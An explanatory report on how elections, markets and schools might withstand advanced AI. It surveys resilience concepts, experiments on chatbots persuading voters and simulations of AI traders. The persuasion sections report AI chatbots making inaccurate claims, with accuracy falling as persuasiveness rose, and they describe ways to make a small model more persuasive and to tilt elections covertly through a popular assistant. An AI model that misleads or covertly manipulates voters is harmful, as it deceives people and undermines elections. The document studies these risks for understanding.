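# How well elections, markets, education and other institutions could withstand advanced AI

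## What it means for an institution to absorb a shock

An institution is a lasting set of rules and organisations that performs a public function, such as choosing a government or pricing shares. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects institutions because many of them rely on certain things being slow or hard to produce. A well-argued letter to a ministry used to take an evening to write, and a pupil's essay was fair evidence that the pupil could write. General-purpose AI systems, which produce text, images, sound and computer code on request, make such things quick and easy to produce. Some institutions may cope easily, while others may stop working for a time or for good. Telling these groups apart is hard, partly because "resilience" has several meanings, and an institution can be resilient in one sense and fragile in another.

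### Function before form

Sociologists define institutions broadly enough to include families and languages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* cites as typical Jonathan Turner's definition, "a complex of positions, roles, norms and values" that organises fairly stable patterns of activity around basic problems of social life. For judging damage, it is more useful to ask what an institution does that people would miss. In *The functions of institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2019) argue that institutions exist and persist because they generate benefits from cooperation, so the function of a particular institution, such as money or traffic rules, is to solve one or more cooperation problems.

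On that reading, an election transfers power without a fight, and it works when the losers accept the result. A stock market prices shares and lets people trade them. A school teaches pupils and certifies what they have learned, and it can lose one of these functions while keeping the other.

Structural Marxists and followers of Michel Foucault reject this picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that institutions serve chiefly as instruments of power, so they would not count every loss of function as a loss to society. The functional definition leaves that dispute open. It settles only whether an institution still works, which doesn't depend on whether it looks the same. A university that replaces take-home essays with oral examinations has changed a good deal but may have lost none of its function. An election held on schedule has lost its function if the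 rules make it impossible for any opposition to win.

### Resisting, recovering and adapting

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. In its cyberattack examples, multi-factor authentication helps organisations resist by keeping some attackers out. Cutting infected machines off from the network helps them absorb an attack, because backup systems can carry on with critical work. Offline copies help them recover, because engineers can rebuild without paying a ransom. Incident reporting and incentives to invest in security help them adapt, leaving them less exposed next time.

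An institution is resilient if it can keep performing its function during a shock or regain it afterwards. Adaptation is slower and means changing the institution so that a given AI capability does less harm once it is widespread. An institution may be good at resilience and bad at adaptation, or the reverse. Recovery also depends on the systems around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York's airports, which reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights continued to run late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

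"Recovering" is also ambiguous, and ecologists noticed this first. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished two properties that his field had tended to treat as one. He used "stability" to mean the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; a system that returns faster and more smoothly is more stable. He used "resilience" to mean the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the parts.

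The forests of eastern Canada have little stability but a great deal of resilience. An insect called the spruce budworm had broken out there six times since the early 1700s, each time destroying much of the mature balsam fir. But the outbreaks also stop the fir from crowding out spruce and birch, and the same mixture of trees grows back. The commercial fish of the Great Lakes were the reverse. Catches stayed high through a long period of intense fishing, then fell suddenly, and the stocks Holling describes showed no sign of returning to their old levels once fishing eased.

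Two decades later, Holling (1996) renamed the pair in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can take before it shifts into a different state, across what other writers call a tipping point. He also warned that managers who hold a system steady can increase its engineering resilience while reducing its ecological resilience. In the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed in intense bursts, which kept a balance between deep-rooted grasses that survive drought and more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers replaced the bursts with steady, moderate grazing by cattle, and the productive grasses took over. The land yielded more for a while, but then a drought that the grassland would once have survived could turn it into shrub.

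The analogy to elections or stock exchanges is fairly loose, since ecosystems cannot plan or pass laws. Holling did see something similar in the agencies that managed such ecosystems, which became more short-sighted as they became more efficient, and lost public trust, although he came to think that a crisis could push them to learn. The analogy holds best for what can be inferred from past recoveries. A market that has recovered within minutes from a dozen small shocks has shown engineering resilience, but this gives little information about how it would handle a large one.

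### Measuring the loss

Earthquake engineers supplied a way to put a number on damage that does heal. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure, Q(t), against time, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The curve drops when the earthquake strikes at time t₀ and climbs back to 100 by time t₁. The loss is the area between the curve and the 100 line:

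L = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

Damage is the average shortfall multiplied by how long it lasts. Suppose a function falls by 40 points and recovers evenly over 10 days. The average shortfall is 20 points, so the total loss is 20 × 10 = 200 point-days. Better resistance that halved the fall, or repairs that took half as long, would reduce the loss to 100. If the function instead falls by only 5 points but never recovers, the loss grows by 5 point-days every day and reaches 200 after 40 days. After a year it is 1,825, about nine times the loss from the larger fall, even though the smaller fall might go unreported.

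The formula needs some care when applied to institutions. Elections take place mostly on a single day every few years, so point-days measure them poorly. The formula also treats a fall of 40 points for 5 days as equal to a fall of 5 points for 40 days, although the deeper fall may push a system into another state and the shallower one may not. The 100 line is the level before the shock, but if pupils' writing slips by 5 points and stays there for a decade, people may come to see the lower level as normal and stop counting the loss.

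### Damage that people can repair, and damage that they cannot

Damage is recoverable if people can still detect the loss of function and undo it with means the damage left intact. It is unrecoverable if the loss persists after its cause has gone because the means of repair were also lost. As an example of recovery, Holling reports that lakes returned to less extreme conditions after towns diverted their sewage elsewhere. The return was slow because nutrients had built up in the sediment.

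Much of the damage that AI could do to institutions falls between the two definitions. Some of it can be repaired, but only with serious disruption. A court can order a national election to be held again, for example, but the country then goes months without a settled government. Other damage can be repaired only for later cohorts. A school that finds its pupils have relied on AI instead of learning can change its teaching next year, and the school may then recover completely, but the pupils who have already left will still have missed that learning.

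Claims that an institution has suffered a permanent loss need more support than they often get. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual preprint, deals with losses on a far larger scale (human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment). Its point that failure to recover by some date does not prove recovery is impossible also applies to a single institution. An assessment should report the failure as "not recovered after ten years", for example, and anyone who calls the loss irreversible should explain why recovery is no longer possible.

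The other point concerns bookkeeping. Adapted to an institution, their accounting reads:

P(permanent loss) = P(crisis) × P(no recovery, given a crisis) + P(permanent loss without any crisis).

An institution can hand over one decision after another, each for good reasons, until nobody is in a position to take them back, all without a crisis. Studies of how institutions recover from crises miss this kind of loss. They can also mislead because safeguards change which crises happen. Suppose that eight of ten crises end in recovery and two in permanent loss, a recovery rate of 80 per cent. A new safeguard then prevents six of the recoverable crises and one of the permanent losses. Two of the remaining three crises end in recovery, so the recovery rate falls to 67 per cent even though the number of permanent losses has halved.

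### Four questions to ask of any institution

These definitions apply cleanly only after the event. Four questions give a rough reading beforehand.

Some kinds of damage are noticed much sooner than others. Traders see a crash in share prices within seconds, but a pupil who has used AI to hand in good essays without learning to write may go unnoticed until they have to write without it.

An institution's ability to absorb a shock depends partly on whether someone can stop the affected process or run it again. Exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount, and examiners can set a second paper. But if a forged recording misleads a voter, nobody can retrieve that person's vote. The only remedy is to repeat the whole election, and a court will want proof that the forgery affected the result.

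An institution is better able to absorb a shock if it has a backstop that is independent of the system it backs up. Paper ballots are a backstop for an electronic count because a software fault cannot alter them. A hiring manager who doubts one AI system's ranking of applicants gains much less by asking a second system built on the same underlying model. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that when essential institutions share models or infrastructure, they may fail at the same time.

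Whether an institution recovers from a shock depends partly on whether the people who would repair the damage keep the power and skill to do so. Judges can annul a stolen election until the winner replaces them, and examiners can go back to marking by hand if enough of them still know how. This is probably the most important factor in whether damage becomes permanent, because without that power and skill, even damage that people have noticed and could in principle undo will remain.

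### The state of AI in 2026

The size of the shock depends on what AI systems can do, which changed quickly during 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues described systems that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, answered expert-level science questions and created photorealistic images. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week. The same systems still struggled with some tasks that look simple, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. By the autumn, these figures were minimum estimates, especially for the length of task an agent could manage. Sienicki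 and Sienicki, writing in October, treat AI assistance with programming, experiments and analysis as demonstrated in particular settings, and sustained self-improvement with little human involvement as still uncertain.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No institution has yet met this shock in full, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Experiments are the best way to establish cause. Researchers randomly assign people to read an AI's argument or study with an AI tutor, then compare them with a control group. These experiments usually measure effects on individuals over days or weeks. Whether an election or a school system would fail also depends on how many people encounter the AI outside the experiment and how everyone else responds. Simulations can put whole markets under strain, but they use artificial traders that may not behave like real ones. Both kinds of study date quickly,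 because by the time a careful one is published, people have often moved on to stronger AI systems.

Observing real elections, markets and courts avoids the artificial setting of an experiment but loses the control group. An election that passes without disruption is weak evidence of resilience if nobody tried hard to disrupt it, or if the tools available that year were poor. History, unlike experiments or recent observation, provides a count of how often institutions have recovered from a breakdown and how long they took. Coups, wars and ambitious presidents caused those breakdowns, so how far the count applies to AI is a matter of judgement. Theory can identify conditions under which a loss would become permanent, but it cannot by itself show how likely those conditions are. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step in a chain leading to permanent loss does not support the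 other steps.

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI in particular, and they drew their examples from earlier shocks that did not involve it. Some researchers therefore try to score preparedness in advance. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) does this for whole countries. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

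## Randomised experiments on persuading voters

Persuasion is a normal part of elections, so AI can change voters' minds without damaging an election. The concern is that one campaign, government or company might use it to cheaply change enough votes to decide the result, with claims that voters cannot easily check. Whether this is possible depends on the persuasion effect and on exposure. The persuasion effect is the difference in opinion or behaviour between people who receive a persuasive message and a control group. Exposure is how many people receive and pay attention to the message outside an experiment. Researchers have measured the persuasion effect far more often than exposure.

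### How the experiments work

Participants are usually members of an online panel who are paid to answer surveys. They rate how far they agree with a political statement, or which of two candidates they prefer, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some to chat by text with an AI system instructed to argue for a position, and others to a control group. The control group chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics or, in some experiments, watches an unrelated video. Everyone then answers the same question again.

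Because chance alone decides who talks to which AI, the groups should be alike on average in age, party and everything else. A difference between their later answers must then come from the conversation, apart from some random error:

persuasion effect = average final rating after the persuasive conversation − average final rating in the control group.

If the two averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 points. This doesn't mean that 8 per cent of the vote has shifted, because everyone might have come to like a policy slightly more without anyone deciding to vote differently. Some researchers therefore also ask people how they would vote, and a few record what people do.

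### Candidates in three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people in the US experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale, and roughly a third of that effect remained a month later.

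The chatbots had more influence on people who initially favoured the other candidate. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the samples were about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one, and the equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. In Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol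 Nawrocki.

These gaps combine the effects of both chatbots, since the comparison group had talked to the rival candidate's chatbot. Lin and colleagues also compared Americans' answers before and after the conversation, and found a shift of 2.1 points towards Harris after a pro-Harris chat and 1.4 points towards Trump after a pro-Trump one. Those figures are probably a better guide to what one side could gain, although a before-and-after comparison has no control group.

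The biggest shift came when about 500 Massachusetts residents discussed a less familiar question, a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Their support moved by more than ten points, plausibly because people hold weaker views on such measures than on Donald Trump. If so, local contests and referendums may be more exposed to AI persuasion than presidential elections.

The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying facts and evidence. In Canada, some were told to avoid both, and the before-and-after gain for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5, though there was no clear difference for Carney. Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that an argument made up of accurate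 claims can still mislead by leaving things out.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved participants 3.6 points more, making it 52 per cent more persuasive. With the older GPT-4o, conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, a slightly larger share than in the US election experiment.

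*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that in US experiments on controversial issues, neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The UK experiments also found little benefit from tailoring, which added only 0.4 points, but they did find an advantage for conversation. The UK result on conversation deserves more weight because it rests on so many people and issues, but the advantage may well vary with the subject and how the researchers set up the chat.

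How a model was trained and instructed mattered more than its size. A tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. They had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade best, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as one version of GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign agency could therefore use a small model with this method to persuade people about as well as a leading company's ordinary chatbot does.

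The most effective instruction was to provide information, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply instructing the models to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Vargiu and Nai report that a chatbot combining the most effective methods shifted opinion by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, but was even less accurate. A campaign that cared only about winning would have a reason to accept the inaccuracy.

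### Opinions and actions

A change of opinion in a survey may never lead to any action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI leads people to act, using 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Participants could then sign on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

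Conversations that changed opinions more did not tend to produce more signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18, which is also indistinguishable from chance. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

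It is hard to estimate a correlation from fifteen conditions, and especially from eight. The strategies also differed little in the signatures they produced, so the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer how people will vote from their answers on an opinion scale.

Opinions shifted mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. Similarly, in the US election experiment, the chatbots changed candidate preference mainly among opponents of the candidate they promoted, but raised the stated likelihood of voting only among that candidate's supporters, by about 2.5 points. At least half of those supporters had already said they were certain to vote, which left little room for an increase.

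A campaign might therefore gain more by getting its hesitant supporters to vote than by converting opponents. This is still a guess, because neither team recorded whether anyone voted. Signing a petition takes a minute or so and came straight after the conversation, while voting takes more effort and may be weeks away.

### A contest with expert persuaders

Campaigns already employ people who are good at changing minds, so comparing AI with them is more useful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared how well leading AI models and several groups of people persuaded others in text conversations about UK policy. Its four studies covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants.

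The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives each group's effect relative to the control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

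| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. An advantage that depends on producing text quickly may not carry over to a doorstep or a public meeting, where people can absorb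 only a limited amount of speech.

Participants were poor at detecting inaccurate claims by the AI, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied. Voters therefore cannot be relied on to filter out false claims during the conversation. Fact-checkers or rival campaigns would have to correct them afterwards, but they would have little to check because the chats are private.

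The fourth study measured donations, though the sums were tiny. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus, and people who had talked to a professional canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, gave 6.6 points more.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

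The change in opinion mostly faded without any intervention, but a vote cast before it faded would still count. The fading protects an election much better from conversations held months before the vote than from those held in the last week of the campaign.

### From a conversation to a vote

All these researchers paid their participants. The median conversation in the policy contest lasted 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from unpaid people. Online panels also have other weaknesses, including AI agents that pose as respondents.

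Suppose that a campaign contacts one million voters, that 2 per cent of them have a conversation with its chatbot, and that 3 in every 100 of those switch their vote. The result is

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 600 votes.

The margin between two candidates could change by 1,200, because each switch takes a vote from one and gives it to the other. That would decide only a very close race. If everyone contacted had a conversation, 30,000 votes would switch at the same rate of persuasion. The effect in this example is limited by how few people have a conversation, and a more eloquent chatbot would do little to change that.

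Two per cent may be too high. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised on Meta's social media platforms and offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9 per cent) made at least two statements to it. At that rate, the campaign in the example would gain about 265 votes. AI-made advertising, which has featured in the 2026 midterm campaigns, doesn't need viewers to reply, but it lacks whatever advantage conversation has.

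Opposing campaigns can use the same tools. The pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots each moved people towards their own candidate, so two campaigns with equal reach might largely cancel each other out. They would not if one had much more money for recruiting listeners, or started using the technology an election earlier. Even if the campaigns cancelled out and the result stayed the same, voters could still hear twice as many inaccurate claims.

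People may also hold the use of AI against a campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to consider an approach from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The description, assigned at random, mentioned either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. On seven-point scales, people rated the AI approach less acceptable than the human one, by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower, but they were no less willing to take part.

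This suggests that the penalty harms a campaign's reputation without reducing the number of conversations, although people had only read a description and might behave differently if a chatbot contacted them. People also seem no less persuaded when they know they are talking to an AI. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or as an AI. A party that needs public trust may hesitate to use such a chatbot, but a covert foreign operation has much less reputation to lose.

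### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues combined exposure and persuasion in a single estimate. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, comparing chatbots with videos. In the first, a chatbot arguing for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by around 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later. In the second, which covered three issues, chatbots did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30–60 seconds.

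The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the lasting persuasion effect. For a YouTube video advertisement, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of $50 per thousand views, or $0.05 per view. They also assumed that an advertisement has only 1 per cent of its survey effect in real life, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter. For the chatbot, they recruited people in three ways and used the full 5-point effect.

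| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, users from Meta paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, members of the survey panel Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The result depends heavily on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's effect would survive outside the survey. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the model used the lowest, 1 per cent. At 14 per cent, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect shrank by the same proportion, its cost would rise to about $340–530. The advertisement would match the chatbot's lowest estimated cost, $48, if it kept just over 2 per cent of its survey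 effect. Chen and colleagues meant their 1 per cent as a cautious assumption and acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect. The range of $48–74 is therefore best read as a favourable case for chatbots in early 2025.

Scale was a further obstacle. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would yield roughly 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield an estimated 57,000 votes, spread across the country.

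Stronger models would lower the cost of each vote. If the chatbot's lasting effect doubled to 10 points, its cost per vote would halve to between $24 and $37. The effect has probably grown since 2025. The chatbots in the cost study wrote fewer than 300 words in a typical conversation, and their instructions stressed listening and rapport. The AI models in the 2026 contest wrote about that many words in every reply and concentrated on information. This difference may explain why the cost study found AI no better than a campaign video while the contest found it better than elite debaters, although the contest compared AI with people typing, not with video. A larger immediate effect would help a campaign only if enough of it lasted until election day, and the campaign would still have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

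Reaching people more cheaply could make a much bigger difference. Nearly all of the chatbot's cost in the Meta trials went on finding people, since running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation. If people were already talking to the chatbot for other reasons, and the 5-point effect still held, the cost would fall to $1 per persuaded voter. The company that runs a popular assistant, or anyone able to alter its instructions, could reach far more people this way than a rival campaign that bought the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar risk, that suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An assistant could also return to a subject many times, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

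## Simulations of AI traders and investors

Researchers cannot yet study a real market in which autonomous AI agents do most of the trading, because none exists. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, estimate that algorithmic trading based on machine learning already makes up 60–70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. But firms still want people to supervise it. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

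Even if AI agents took over a market, it would be hard to tell from prices alone what they were doing. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, point out that traders can seem to copy one another when they merely have the same information. Researchers therefore build small artificial markets in which they control what each agent knows and can work out what it should do.

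### A fund that investors can flee

A mutual fund pools investors' money and lets them redeem their shares for cash. If many redeem at once, the fund must sell assets quickly at poor prices, and the investors who stay lose money. As in a bank run, an investor may therefore leave a sound fund only because others might leave first.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, turned this problem into a game for AI investors. Fifty investors hold one share each. Twenty of them always stay, and the other 30 choose. Anyone who redeems gets 1. Anyone who stays gets

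payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where W is the number who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments, or its "fundamentals". The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1.

Suppose θ is 0.6. If nobody else redeems, staying pays 1.2, which beats the 1 from redeeming. If 20 others redeem, staying pays exactly 1, and if all 29 others do, it pays only 0.79. For any θ between 0.5 and about 0.77, the right choice depends on what everyone else does. Whatever the others do, an investor should redeem below that range and stay above it.

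The researchers tested two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. These investors knew nothing about the rules and played 500,000 rounds, keeping a running estimate of what each choice was worth. The second kind was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, which received the rules in writing and made a single decision. Each of the 30 investors was a separate run of R1 with the same instructions.

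In the basic game, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language models made the right choice when θ was very low or very high but split when it was in the middle. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort their written reasoning. In some runs the model assumed that the others would stay, in some it assumed that they would play safe, and in some it treated both as equally likely. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make identical models choose differently, because the theory gives no single answer in that range.

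The researchers then added the risk of default, so that the fund paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, before the cost of redemptions. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should not change its decision. The language models barely changed theirs. The Q-learning investors redeemed far more, even when θ was as high as about 0.85 and the fund was sound. At θ = 0.8, staying would have paid 1.6 on average if everyone had stayed, and 1.05 if all the other active investors had left.

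### How a loss can teach the wrong lesson

The cause lies in how Q-learning updates its estimates. After each round, the investor revises the value of the choice it has just made:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Q is the estimated value of that choice, r is the payoff it just produced, and α is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the latest payoff gets.

Suppose that staying invested earns 10 three times out of four and loses 10 the fourth time, so it is worth 5 on average. The investor has correctly learned this value, and α is 0.5. Then a loss comes, and the estimate becomes

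5 + 0.5 × (−10 − 5) = −2.5.

The investor now redeems, because redeeming pays a safe 1. Redeeming gives it no new information about staying, so its estimate remains at −2.5 and it never learns that staying pays off on average. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

An occasional random choice could help the investor. One more try at staying would probably earn 10, which would raise the estimate to 3.75. But Q-learning programs usually experiment less over time because experiments cost money. In the fund game, the chance of a random choice fell below 1 per cent by the end.

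The learning rate in that game was only 0.1, so one default cut the estimate by just a tenth. At θ = 0.8, five defaults in a row would take an estimate of 1.6 down to 0.94, below the safe payoff. The chance of a default in all five of any given five rounds is only about 1 in 3,000, but such a run is almost certain to happen eventually. A default also hits all the investors who stayed at once, which helps explain why they ended up leaving together.

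Anand and colleagues tested how far the result depended on their assumptions. When investors got back 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, they no longer redeemed at levels of θ where staying was clearly better. Slower learning only delayed the redemptions. When the fund could run out of cash, so that some investors who redeemed got nothing, investors redeemed at even higher values of θ, up to about 0.95.

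The simulation probably overstates the problem by letting its investor learn only from its own payoffs. A real investor who has left a fund can look up how it has done since. A firm would probably also train its program on past prices, including those of assets it never held. The hot stove effect is a greater danger for systems that learn mainly from their own trades, especially when there is no public record of how the options they passed up performed.

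When each run received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all of them assumed that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and redemptions closely followed the theory. Anand and colleagues suggest that private information could make such models more predictable in practice. However, the written reasoning shows that many runs had recognised a standard problem from game theory, and the researchers did not repeat this test with instructions in everyday language. Wording did affect choices elsewhere, as fewer models took the option equivalent to redeeming when the researchers replaced the fund with a choice between "Action A" and "Action B".

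### Whether language models follow the crowd

Herding means that many investors make the same trade because they copy one another or reason alike. Hansen and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, tested whether language models copy one another. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, replacing its 32 financial professionals with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

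Participants trade an asset that will turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and says whether it would buy, sell or do nothing. A participant herds if it would follow the majority regardless of its own signal. In a second version, there may have been no news, in which case the asset's value stays at 50. The figures below are percentages of decisions and come from slides that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June.

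| Behaviour | People, news certain | AI, news certain | People, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Herded | 4.9 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 |

The AI averages don't show how much the models differed. When news was certain, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 98 per cent of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37 per cent. But none of the four models herded.

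The models' independence from the crowd is less reassuring than it looks, because it came partly from ignoring useful information. In the second version, herding is sometimes the most profitable choice, because earlier trades reveal what other people know. In one round the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 if its own signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, its valuations would have been 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought either way.

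Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on making the most profitable decision. Herding rose from 0 to 47 per cent of decisions, and the average expected profit roughly quadrupled. Trading firms would have a strong incentive to give their models similar guidance, so the original rate of zero is a poor forecast of how commercial systems will behave. This kind of herding can help prices reflect the facts sooner, but it can also make them move faster and overshoot.

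Every participant in the experiment had its own independent signal, so about seven in ten would buy on good news and three in ten would sell. The experiment therefore also leaves out the other route to herding, in which traders all read the same report, interpret it in the same way and make the same trade without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee acknowledge this concern and set it aside.

Models can also share odd biases. When red meant good news and green meant bad, the proportion of decisions that followed the signal fell from 98.5 to 50.8 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded the wrong way on both signals. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* also found that cues irrelevant to payoffs changed language models' investment recommendations. Garcia (2026) found that demand from language-model investors fell by 45 per cent when a stock suddenly became popular, whereas people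 tend to buy more. This could dampen a craze, but if many investors used the same model, they might all avoid the same stock.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

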